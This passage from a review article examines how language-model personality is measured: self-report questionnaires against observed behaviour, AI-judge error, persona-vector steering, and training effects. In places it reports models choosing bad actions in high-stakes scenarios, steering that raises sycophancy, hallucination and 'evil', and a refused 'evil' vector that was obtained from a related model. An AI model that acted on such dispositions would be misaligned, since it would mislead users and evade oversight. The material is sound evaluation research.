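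His factor analysis kept 100 of the 240 statements and grouped them into five factors. The factors were much the same in the first and second halves of the runs. When he left out each of the 17 developers in turn, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed in their original factor, although the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for restaurant recommendations, and gave each one to each of the 25 models five times, producing 2,500 replies. He had 151 people rate 300 of the replies on five statements, one for each factor. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the replies except those from their own developer's models.

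| Factor | What a high score describes | Self-report with human ratings | Human ratings with AI judges | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, structured and engaged replies | .18 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | Staying within the request, withholding judgement | −.10 | .25 | .55 |
| Guardedness | Caution, refusing ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 | .78 |
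| Boldness | Originality, confidence, strong opinions | .10 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | Disclaimers, preambles, offers to continue | .40 | .53 | .56 |
| Average | | .09 | .51 | |

The final column allows for noise in the measurements. If two measures are unreliable, they can't correlate perfectly even when the underlying qualities do. The limit is

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

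The self-reports were very reliable, but the ratings were less so, which limits how strongly the two can correlate. For verbosity, the highest correlation these reliabilities allow is √(.99 × .31), or about .56, so the observed .40 is 71% of the maximum. The correlations for the other four factors remain weak after the same correction, between −.18 and .26.

Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (r = .12), even though verbosity is easy to observe and so may be easier for a model to describe. It predicted offers of further help a little better (r = .35). The models' answers seem to reflect unrequested extras more than length.

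The questionnaire's failure to predict guardedness is the most surprising, because human raters and AI judges agreed more on this trait than on any other. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers put it slightly below average for guardedness, but people rated its replies almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it two standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

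The result for guardedness may not be settled, because only four of the 20 prompts were meant to bring out caution. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, gives a model little reason to be cautious. On the four caution prompts alone, the correlation was .35, compared with −.14 across all 20. The 95% confidence interval still included zero, and Contreras treats the result as a lead for future research.

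Self-reported responsiveness correlated more strongly with AI judges' ratings (.53) than with people's (.18), so a researcher who had used only AI judges might have concluded that the scale was valid. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = .042) and wouldn't survive a correction for testing five factors. It may arise because the judges and the tested models have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

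Contreras's rating statements describe what chatbots do, so his results are hard to attribute to traits borrowed from humans. The results could still reflect the rating format. His scenarios covered the same behaviours as the statements, but the rankings of the 25 models on the two formats were unrelated (r = −.07). His five factors also come from patterns in how models describe themselves, and an analysis of how they behave might have produced different factors.

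#### What 25 models can show

Contreras's correlations compare models with one another, which is the right comparison for a default trait, whereas Han and colleagues' regressions are within a model. But a sample of 25 models is small. If the true correlation for verbosity is .40, a study of 25 independent models would have only about a 50% chance of finding it statistically significant, and an 80% chance would require about 50 models. The published intervals run from −.18 to .70 for verbosity and from −.49 to .16 for guardedness.

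The average over all five factors is more precise, and its interval of −.07 to .18 rules out a moderate link, at least for these prompts and raters. Even if the true average is .18, correcting for noise would raise it only to about .28. The effective sample is smaller than 25, since 12 of the models come from four developers.

### Asking about one specific act

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), the group that ran the card-game study, replied to these findings in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds .20. A weak link in models may therefore be a fault of the questionnaire rather than of models in particular.

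This defence works better for one task than for an average over many. Suppose a trait correlates at .20 with each of several acts, and the acts correlate with one another at .10. The correlation between the trait and the average of k acts is then

k × .20 / √[k + k(k − 1) × .10]

which is .48 for twelve acts. In Contreras's study, each model's human ratings covered between 7 and 19 different replies. If his factors had predicted behaviour as well as human traits do, he could have expected a higher average than .09, although his noisy ratings would have hidden part of the link.

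Kocielnik and colleagues suggest asking about the exact behaviour instead. They use the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude towards it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. People's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about .47.

The researchers tested 11 models, seven of them open, on the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence and stereotyping. Each task had two policies, which in the card game were avoiding losses and seeking gains. The questionnaire asked about one of the policies, for example whether the model intended to follow it. The model then did the task in the same conversation, and the researchers scored how well its behaviour fitted that policy. Each model had 54 observations per task, from 27 combinations of settings for each of the two policies.

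Within one conversation, answers to specific questions correlated with behaviour at .40 on average for the card game, sycophancy and honesty. On the same three tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07, and none of these correlations differed significantly from zero. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that answers to specific questions predict behaviour about as well in models as in people.

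However, the human figure describes differences between people, while the .40 describes changes within a single model. Much of the .40 comes from switching between the two policies. The sycophancy and honesty observations form two separate clusters, one for each policy, with no steady trend within either. Only the card game shows a trend within each policy.

The questionnaire also changed the behaviour it was meant to predict, because questions about a policy partly act as an instruction to follow it. Models turned over 8.1 cards on average after questions about avoiding losses and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains. They almost never gave in to the user's opinion after questions about independent judgement, but did so 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain. When the task was given in a separate conversation without the questionnaire, they gave in 55% of the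 time.

The Big Five questionnaire mentions no policy, so it couldn't produce the same switch. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the comparison is uneven, and argue that specificity is the advantage they wanted to test. But the Big Five had very little chance of predicting behaviour in this design. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same settings in another conversation, the shifts in Big Five scores hardly recurred, with correlations of .01 to .10. The small movements around each model's usual score were mostly noise, which can't predict behaviour. The near-zero results therefore don't show whether the usual score itself predicts anything.

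#### Separate conversations

A default trait should affect what a model does in a new conversation, where it can't see its questionnaire answers. Kocielnik and colleagues also ran this test, giving the tasks without any policy. The table shows the correlations for intention in the card game, sycophancy and stereotyping tasks, and for attitude in the honesty task.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
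|---|---|---|
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 |

The average for the first three tasks in the table falls from about .47 to .21, and nearly all of what remains comes from honesty. The honesty result depends mainly on three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of .86 to .97. Seven of the others had correlations of .15 or lower. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the best performer in Han and colleagues' study, fell from .72 to −.14.

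These correlations need careful reading because the researchers scored the behaviour against both policies even though it no longer followed a policy. Suppose a model rates cautious play 6 out of 7 and bold play 3, and then turns over few cards every time. Its behaviour might score .8 for fit with the cautious policy and .2 for fit with the bold one. The policy the model rated higher is then also the better fit, so the correlation is close to 1 even though the model behaved the same way throughout.

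A positive correlation means that a model favours the policy it follows. This comes closer to measuring a default trait than the results from a shared conversation do. But each model provides only one such comparison per task, repeated with 27 combinations of settings. The confidence intervals treat all 54 observations as independent, so they are probably much too narrow.

The same scoring can explain the negative result for stereotyping. The models tended to favour the policy of sorting words without bias, but then made stereotyped pairings under nearly all settings. Their behaviour therefore fitted the policy they had rated lower, which gives a strong negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing it more. A simpler explanation is that the models' stated intentions had little effect on their pairings. In the shared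 conversations, when the policy changed, the shifts in stated intention and raw bias score were only weakly correlated (r = .16).

They also gave each model 30 different personas. The personas made the questionnaire answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but didn't produce a clear positive correlation in any model that had lacked one. The honesty correlation fell from .53 to .38.

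#### Differences between models

Kocielnik and colleagues use regressions to separate changes within a model from differences between the 11 models. The differences between models are the ones that matter for a default profile, and the results for these do not fully fit the claim that the Big Five predicts nothing.

Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game, as theory predicts, with a standardised coefficient of .63 and a 95% interval of .21 to 1.05. Models with higher openness scores were more biased, the opposite of the prediction. The other six Big Five links weren't significant, but some estimates were very uncertain. For example, the coefficient linking conscientiousness to honesty was .68, with an interval of −.26 to 1.63. The specific questions predicted behaviour no better here. Of the seven links tested, only the one between intention and play in the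 card game was significant, with a coefficient of .24.

All of these figures come from conversations that included both the Big Five questionnaire and the task, so answering the questionnaire could have affected how models behaved in the task. After answering it, models turned over 13.2 cards on average, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire, and gave in to the user 17% of the time instead of 55%. A link between scores and behaviour in the same conversation may not hold when the task is given in a new one.

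For separate conversations, the paper reports differences between models only for the specific questions, and the coefficients are close to zero. The scoring probably makes this inevitable. If a model's behaviour fits one policy at .8 and the opposite policy at .2, the average is .5, as it is for every other model. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports can still help people choose between models, because differences in the answers go with differences in behaviour. The support for that advice is weak, since only two of the 15 links tested on 11 models were significant and in the expected direction.

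A stronger test would use at least 50 models from many developers. Researchers would give the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, measure each behaviour on its original scale and average it over many situations. They would then compare the models' average scores with their average behaviour.

### What a score can be used for

A questionnaire score can describe how a model answers a given set of questions under a given prompt. Developers can therefore use it to check whether an update or a persona prompt has changed the model's self-description, as long as the questionnaire and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Contreras offers his own questionnaire for this purpose and advises against using it to select models or certify their safety. Scores can also help developers decide what to test next. If an update halves a model's guardedness score, the developer has a reason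 to check whether the model now accepts requests it used to refuse.

A questionnaire score can't replace that check. A low guardedness score isn't evidence that a model will accept ambiguous requests, nor is a high agreeableness score evidence that it will flatter its users. Small differences in scores aren't a sound basis for choosing the safer of two models. Agreement between a model's answers and an AI judge's ratings isn't enough to show how the model behaves either, unless people have confirmed those ratings.

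Questions about a specific act may be more useful than questions about broad traits, but only after someone has shown that the answers predict that act for that model. The questions and the task also need to be in separate conversations, because the questions may change the result. Measuring the behaviour directly is usually simpler. For example, a developer who wants to know how often a model gives in to mistaken users can present it with a few hundred mistaken claims and count how often it gives in. Researchers who can read a model's activations can also use persona vectors.

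## Measuring character from a model's text and activations

Counting how often a model gives in to mistaken users measures only one behaviour. To get a broader profile without relying on the model's self-reports, researchers can have people or another AI model rate the text it writes, or they can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes.

### Rating what models write

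According to *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, the psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared texts by seven models with texts by 70 people. Four of the models have open weights (Llama-3, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Orca 2), and the others were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Models and people filled in German questionnaires about self-esteem and the Big Five, then answered open questions about their interests, hopes for the future and usual behavior under stress. Each model did this ten times, which gave 70 texts by models and 70 by people. Ten people and six chatbots read the texts and rated the writers' personalities.

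The models scored higher than the people on the questionnaires for conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Human raters who read the texts also tended to score the models higher than the human authors on every trait, especially emotional stability. The ratings therefore match the self-descriptions on how chatbots as a group differ from people. Seven models are too few to show reliably whether the two also match on which model is the most agreeable, because a correlation across seven models has to reach about .75 to be statistically significant.

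The human raters may partly have been rating their idea of a chatbot. They could tell whether a person or a model had written a text 83% of the time, and they mentioned the length and stilted language of the AI texts as clues. Someone who recognises a chatbot may well call it calm for that reason alone. The researchers could check this by comparing the scores of AI texts that raters mistook for human with the scores of those they recognised. The chatbots identified the source correctly only 67% of the time. They also rated the human writers more generously than the human raters did, for example on openness and self-esteem.

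The texts in this study, such as answers about how one behaves under stress, avoid the response bias that comes with a five-point scale, but they are still self-reports. Replies to ordinary requests avoid this problem, which is why Song and colleagues used the probabilities of such replies and Contreras had people rate the replies.

Ordinary replies can also reveal differences that no Big Five item covers. For example, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was wordy and used a lot of emoji on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces an open-source toolkit for measuring the traits models exhibit, mentions concerns about this version.

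### Errors by AI judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most researchers have an AI model do the rating. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used an AI judge to check 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models for good and bad behaviour. In the cases that experts reviewed, the judge agreed with the majority of them 83.3% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

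κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of .667 implies a chance agreement of about 50%. It also means the judge's agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

If the experts were right, the judge was wrong in about one case in six. Random errors of this size make models look more alike. Suppose one model shows a behaviour in 60% of its conversations and another in 45%. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, it will report about 57% and 47%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10. Errors that favour one model are worse, because they can create a gap that doesn't exist. A judge might give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. Raters can also disagree more about a score from 0 to 100 for a trait like openness than about whether a reply shows one observable behaviour. Even on factors written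 for chatbots, Contreras's human raters and AI judges agreed only moderately.

### How a persona vector is made

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, the activation, for every token. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these lists. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, building on earlier work that steered Llama 2 in a similar way. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used it as follows:

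1. They wrote two system messages for each trait, one instructing the model to show the trait and the other instructing it not to.
2. They gave the model the same questions under both messages and collected the replies.
3. At a chosen layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind.
4. They subtracted one average from the other.

In symbols, with h standing for the average activation of a reply,

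v = mean of h (trait shown) − mean of h (trait not shown)

The subtraction removes most of what the two sets of replies share, such as language and topics. The remainder should mainly reflect the trait, but it also includes anything else the two system messages changed. If the "extraverted" assistant's replies are longer and have more exclamation marks, the vector will include those differences too.

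Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the average is (4, 1, 5) for replies that show the trait and (1, 1, 1) for those that don't, the vector is (3, 0, 4), and its length is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5. To score a new reply, a researcher projects its activation onto the vector:

score = (h · v) / |v|

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A reply with the activation (2, 6, 3) scores (6 + 0 + 12) / 5 = 3.6. The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4, so this reply is 44% of the way from the lower score to the higher one. The 6 in the middle doesn't affect the score, because the vector has a zero there.

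The same vector can change what the model writes. While the model generates a reply, the software adds a multiple of it to the activation:

h → h + αv

With α = 0.5, the activation in the example becomes (3.5, 6, 5) and its score rises from 3.6 to 6.1. The later layers use the changed activation, which alters the probabilities of the next token. Researchers call this steering. If steering with a vector makes the replies more sarcastic, that is evidence that the vector is related to sarcasm, although it may also affect other things.

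### An audit of 53 traits

Earlier studies had made vectors for only a few traits. Zeng and colleagues made them for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nineteen are general traits, including the Big Five, sarcasm, optimism and sycophancy. The other 34 concern talking to patients, teaching young children and carrying out tasks as an agent.

For each trait, the models answered questions with no persona, and gpt-oss-20b rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The default scores in this study therefore come from an AI judge reading text and not from projecting activations. The researchers then repeated the questions with the vector added at different layers and at strengths of up to α = 2.5. They sorted the traits into three groups:

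- **Natural:** the default score is at least 70, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the default score is below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the default score is below 70 and steering adds little, or the researchers couldn't make a usable vector.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
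|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients | 17 | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General | 19 | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Teaching children | 8 | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Agent tasks | 9 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Total | 53 | 24, 28, 1 | 29, 18, 6 |

#### What the models do by default

The two models were most alike in the professional settings. Both showed all nine agent traits by default, including resourcefulness, curiosity and ethical behaviour. With children, both were patient, gentle and respectful without steering. With patients, both showed the same six traits by default: empathy, trustworthiness, emotional containment (staying calm when a patient is upset), epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), noticing strain in the relationship, and repairing the relationship after a mistake.

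A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 patient-related traits as desirable, including all six natural ones. That would happen by chance only about once in 1,800 times. But the agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because names such as "excessive validation" and "premature reassurance" already imply that the behaviour is bad. Most developers would train a model away from such behaviour, and most psychologists would reject it.

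The general traits differed more. Qwen3-8B had only three natural ones, including talkativeness, so at most two of the Big Five were natural. Neuroticism was steerable, and steering could raise it a good deal, which fits the low neuroticism scores most models get on questionnaires. But models also usually score high on questionnaires for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and at least one of these didn't qualify as natural here. The results may still be consistent, because a judge's score of 70 out of 100 has no fixed equivalent on a questionnaire's five-point scale.

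gpt-oss-20b had more natural general traits than Qwen3-8B and also more that resisted steering, including some personality traits that moved easily in Qwen3-8B. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its later training pushed it more firmly towards some dispositions and away from others. An alternative is that gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies generously, which could account for some of the extra natural traits. The researchers did compare it with another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on replies from a third model, and the two gave similar patterns. But they compared them on only three traits, none from the Big Five, and the comparison couldn't detect a preference for its own writing. A second judge for the default replies would be a cheap check.

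Zeng and colleagues call the comparison between the two models exploratory because they also differ in developer, size and training. Both models are also far from the current frontier. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 among the leading open-weight models.

#### What steering changed

Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or unwelcome behaviour. At full strength it raised hyperbole by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, averaged over the layers tested. It also raised impoliteness by 41 points and hallucination (making up facts) by 39 in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy by 33 in gpt-oss-20b. The agent traits rose by less than 4 points on average in either model.

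Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults themselves. This result is partly inevitable because of the scale. A trait with a default score of 95 can't rise by more than 5 points, so it will count as natural whatever the vector does. Subtracting the vector would be more informative because it would show whether a natural trait can be reduced, but the researchers didn't do this systematically.

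Some vectors lowered the trait they were meant to raise. Adding the humour vector to gpt-oss-20b lowered its humour score by 27 points, and adding the empathy vector lowered its empathy score by 8. Strong steering at an unsuitable layer may damage the text, which would lower the score of any trait that started high. Researchers could test this by adding random vectors of the same length. If those also reduce humour and empathy, the drop isn't specific to the trait. Zeng and colleagues list this control among those they didn't run.

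They also steered Qwen3-8B with two general traits at once, in all 171 possible pairs. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both became much weaker than when steered alone in 40. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits, such as anger and evil. The researchers see the natural traits as anchors. But they applied both vectors at full strength, so the combined push was usually larger than either alone, which may be why some of these pairs failed. Repeating them with each vector at half strength would show whether the traits really conflict or the combined push was too strong.

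The term "intractable" describes the procedure. For instance, gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples for the "evil" vector, but a vector made from a related model with different training did bring out the trait.

#### How much depends on the questions

Zeng and colleagues' questions were meant to bring out the trait being measured, so the default scores describe replies to leading prompts. One of the humour questions is "Tell me a joke." A model that responds with a joke is following an instruction, so its humour score doesn't show whether it jokes unprompted. Low scores have the opposite problem, since a model that answers a question about first impressions without exaggerating isn't necessarily suppressing a tendency to exaggerate.

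Many of the questions for the agent traits describe a situation and ask how the model would proceed. The model describes good conduct without having to carry it out, so for these nine traits the method is again close to self-report. The earlier studies of behaviour give little reason to assume that a model acts as it describes. One of the extraversion questions is about how someone should talk to strangers at a community event, so the judge has to infer the model's extraversion from its advice to another person.

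Vectors also contribute less to the default profile than the method's name suggests. Zeng and colleagues predicted each trait's group from its default score alone, without steering, and were right for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. In nine of the ten errors, the full procedure labelled a trait natural although its default score was below 70. This doesn't fit the published definition unless the shorter test gave a different score. They advise treating the labels as a rough division, which seems right.

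### Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B

A persona vector is computed from two extremes of a trait, but the Big Five traits vary by degree. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, therefore looked for directions in the model's activations that track the whole range of scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain each answer. This gave each character five trait scores and a written self-description.

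They then put the descriptions in the system message, had the model answer ten general questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all the characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

s = w · a + b

Here s is the trait score, a is the average activation, w is the direction and b is a constant. A trait measured by ten five-point items can take only 41 values, while the activations of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than scores, a regression can fit almost any set of scores, so a good fit would prove little.

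Frising and Balcells ran a better test on new material. They prompted the model with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait, and projected the activations onto the directions. The projections separated the two kinds of adjective well, particularly in the middle and later layers, so the directions must capture something general about how Llama represents these traits.

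The directions for different traits also overlapped very little, so Llama may represent the traits separately when it plays characters. But small overlaps are normal in a space this large, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Directions for the same trait, taken from different parts of the text, did resemble each other, which is stronger evidence than the small overlaps. As with Serapio-García and colleagues' personas, separate representations wouldn't show that models differ from one another along five separate traits.

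#### Where steering failed

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave Llama five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. As they increased the steering strength α from negative to positive, its choices changed from introverted to extraverted in a few sudden steps. Beyond about 0.4 in either direction, Llama produced gibberish. Six of the ten statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the directions, so this was a fairly easy test.

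Steering worked reliably only with directions calculated from the average activation over the whole prompt. Directions from the average over the reply were less reliable, and those from the prompt's last token failed. When the system message described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength tested, and the model kept choosing statements that fitted the description.

Steering also made little visible difference to longer answers, such as those about a difficult decision or a dissatisfied customer. The researchers judged this by reading the outputs, so they could have missed small changes. They suggest that the situation may determine the tone, since a reply to a dissatisfied customer will be polite with or without steering.

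Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, produced large changes in free text. They added their vectors at every step of the reply, while Frising and Balcells added theirs only at the last token of the prompt, which may be too brief to affect a long answer. The two studies also used different models and traits. A failure to steer is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks a trait, as is a refusal to answer a questionnaire.

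The Llama directions also depend on questionnaires, because the scores behind them are the model's own answers in character. Any errors in how Llama rates its characters therefore carry over. If Llama leaned towards agreement by the same amount for every character, w would stay the same, but b and any default score calculated from the equation would be wrong.

### Comparing vectors from two models

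Vectors from two models can't be compared directly. The hundredth number in an activation from Qwen3-8B has no particular connection to the hundredth number in one from gpt-oss-20b, and the activations differ in length. The numbers also differ in scale, so a projection of 3.6 in one model may be stronger or weaker than a projection of 5 in another. The most effective layer for steering was usually the 20th in Qwen3-8B and the 15th in gpt-oss-20b, and even at each model's best layer, the same steering strength α would not steer both models equally strongly.

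One possible remedy is to rescale the scores so that 0 is the average reply without the trait and 1 is the average reply with it, as in the 44% above. But both ends depend on how each model responds to the instructions. Suppose a second model exaggerates more when told to be agreeable, so its two averages are twice as far apart. A default reply equally far from the low end would then score 22% instead of 44%, and the second model would look less agreeable only because of that exaggeration.

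A fairer comparison would start with a shared set of texts that people have rated for each trait. Researchers could run these texts through both models, work out how each model's projections relate to the human ratings, and use that relationship to convert the projections of the model's default replies into the units of the ratings. If the conversion also worked on rated texts that the researchers had held back, the two models' profiles would be on the same scale. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Frising and Balcells tried this. Their vectors show what a model can represent and how much a given amount of steering changes it, but the only default scores in their work that can be compared between models come from an AI judge.

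## How training produces the default profile

A model's default profile has to come from its weights, since steering changes its replies only while the software adds the vector. Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining produces the base model, which most developers then train on example conversations (supervised tuning) and on pairs of replies with one marked as better (preference tuning). When a developer publishes the intermediate versions, researchers can test the model after each stage.

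### Different text, different scores

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested whether the subject of the training text changes a base model's trait scores. They made eleven copies of the base version of Llama 3 8B and trained each one further on text from different fields, such as court opinions or medical papers. Every copy got about 68.6 million tokens, the size of the smallest collection. The task was still next-token prediction. The researchers then gave all the models a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 items, a longer version of the one by Jiang and colleagues. These are the scores of the original and five of the copies:

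| Added text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Medical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Classic books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Court opinions | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Technical forums, code | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
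| Scientific preprints, mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |

The copies had the same starting point, amount of text and training settings, so the differences between them must come from the text or from chance. Wang and colleagues report one training run per copy. Training two copies on different samples of the same collection would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The scores are also all close to neutral. Random answers from 1 to 5 would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The original Llama's averages run from 3.07 to 3.33 and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44, so its profile looks much like random answering. If the items divide about evenly among the traits, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.09. Across the eleven copies, the scores' standard deviations are close to that standard error for agreeableness (0.09) and extraversion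 (0.10), but higher for openness and conscientiousness (both 0.15).

Some of the differences may come from response bias. The copy trained on medical text had the highest openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism of the eleven, and tied for the highest extraversion. In people, high neuroticism doesn't usually go with high conscientiousness, but a slight tendency to agree with questionnaire items could raise both. Separate scores for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would show whether this happened.

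#### The style of the text

Wang and colleagues also looked for features of the text that could explain the scores. They calculated five measures from 200,000 tokens of each copy's training text, and expected each measure to affect a particular trait. The correlations in the last column are calculated from their published figures for the eleven copies.

| Measure | Definition | Expected effect | Correlation with the trait |
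|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative ratio | Share of sentences that are commands | Higher extraversion | −.32 |
| Type-token ratio | Different words divided by all words | Higher openness | −.13 |
| Complexity | Average sentence length in tokens | Higher conscientiousness | .34 |
| Sentiment variance | Standard deviation of how positive the sentences are | Higher neuroticism | −.32 |
| Detachment | Third-person pronouns minus "I", "we" and "you", divided by all tokens | Lower agreeableness | −.09 |

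With eleven copies, a correlation has to reach about .60 to be statistically significant. None of these five does, and three have the opposite sign from the one predicted. Extraversion was lower than the original model's in all eleven copies, including the one trained on the mathematics text, which had by far the most commands.

Wang and colleagues explain the exceptions by combining measures. They suggest that the copy trained on mathematical writing became agreeable because "we" appears so often in that text. Technical forums contain even more personal pronouns, but the copy trained on them became less agreeable, which the researchers attribute to the frustration in posts about errors. The copy trained on business emails and forums doesn't fit this account. Its training text had about as many personal pronouns as the technical forums and nearly as much variation in sentiment, yet the copy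 had the third-highest agreeableness score, 3.08.

The paper calls these links causal, but the researchers only measured the style of the text and did not vary it on its own. To test a link, they could rewrite one collection to use more commands while keeping the content the same, then train one copy of the model on each version. The experiment shows that changing the training text can change the scores, but not which feature of the text is responsible.

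The paper's other main claim is that weaker social traits help a model with difficult reasoning, and its main example is the copy trained on technical forums and code. But the original Llama, which had the highest extraversion score, did better than that copy in all seven subject groups of the harder knowledge test.

### What a base model's answer can mean

Given "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and a rating scale, a base model predicts which rating comes next in such a document. The "I" refers to whoever might have filled in the form, most likely a person. With no other clues, a perfect predictor's probabilities would match the distribution of answers in its training text, and its expected score would be the average of those respondents' scores. Its answers would then vary because they reflect many different people, not because they come from one unstable character.

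Base models can be good at this kind of prediction. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that base versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 predicted people's responses better than the tuned versions did, in a comparison based on about 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments. But the records used in that comparison include each person's full run through an experiment, which gives a model much more information than a single item does. Given only an item and a scale, a base model may do little more than follow formatting patterns, as the near-random scores of Llama 3 8B suggest.

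The answer is easier to interpret if the researcher specifies who is speaking. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then told each one that it was an AI. One had been trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had been trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly when the stakes were high.

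The models then chose between a good and a bad action in a series of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the good examples 9%. On questions the researchers had written no matching documents for, the rates were 40% and 6%. But the models' Big Five scores hardly differed, and Tice and colleagues conclude that their documents had a "fairly narrow effect on general personality".

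Results on the Dark Triad were harder to explain. The good examples lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the lowest scores came from an additional model trained on filtered web text and the *bad* examples.

Some effects of pretraining survived later training. After the same supervised and preference tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. So two developers could use the same tuning data and get different assistants if their pretraining data differed.

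### From base model to assistant

Han and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had at most 8 billion parameters each. They fitted a logistic regression that used the questionnaire scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a tuned model. Higher openness (coefficient 1.48), higher agreeableness (0.74) and lower neuroticism (−1.20) predicted a tuned model. Extraversion and conscientiousness weren't significant predictors.

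These figures are logistic coefficients, which describe odds. If openness is one standard deviation higher and the other scores stay the same, the odds that the model is a tuned one are e^1.48, or 4.4, times as high. Han and colleagues read the figures as distances, which would make tuned models about 1.5 standard deviations more open than base models. The direction of the change is clear, but the coefficient doesn't give its size. Conscientiousness may have changed too, because the regression gives a trait little weight if the other traits already carry the same information.

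Tuned models also varied less on every trait except agreeableness. The paper's text reports a 40% drop in variation for the Big Five, but a figure caption reports 60–66%. A drop makes sense if the base model's answers reflect many possible writers and tuning narrows them to one.

The comparisons by Zierahn and colleagues also suggest that tuning moves scores towards socially desirable traits. This fits their finding that models barely differ. If every developer pushes its models in the same direction, the average profile changes but the models stay close together.

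The change in self-description doesn't consistently carry over to other text. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions, using a questionnaire about values such as benevolence and power and the probabilities the models assigned to replies to real users. Questionnaire scores for prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores for the same values based on reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five.

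Tuning changed the replies in much the same way in all four pairs. The average cosine similarity between the pairs' changes was .78, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation. But within each pair, the changes in replies didn't resemble the changes on the questionnaire (−.10).

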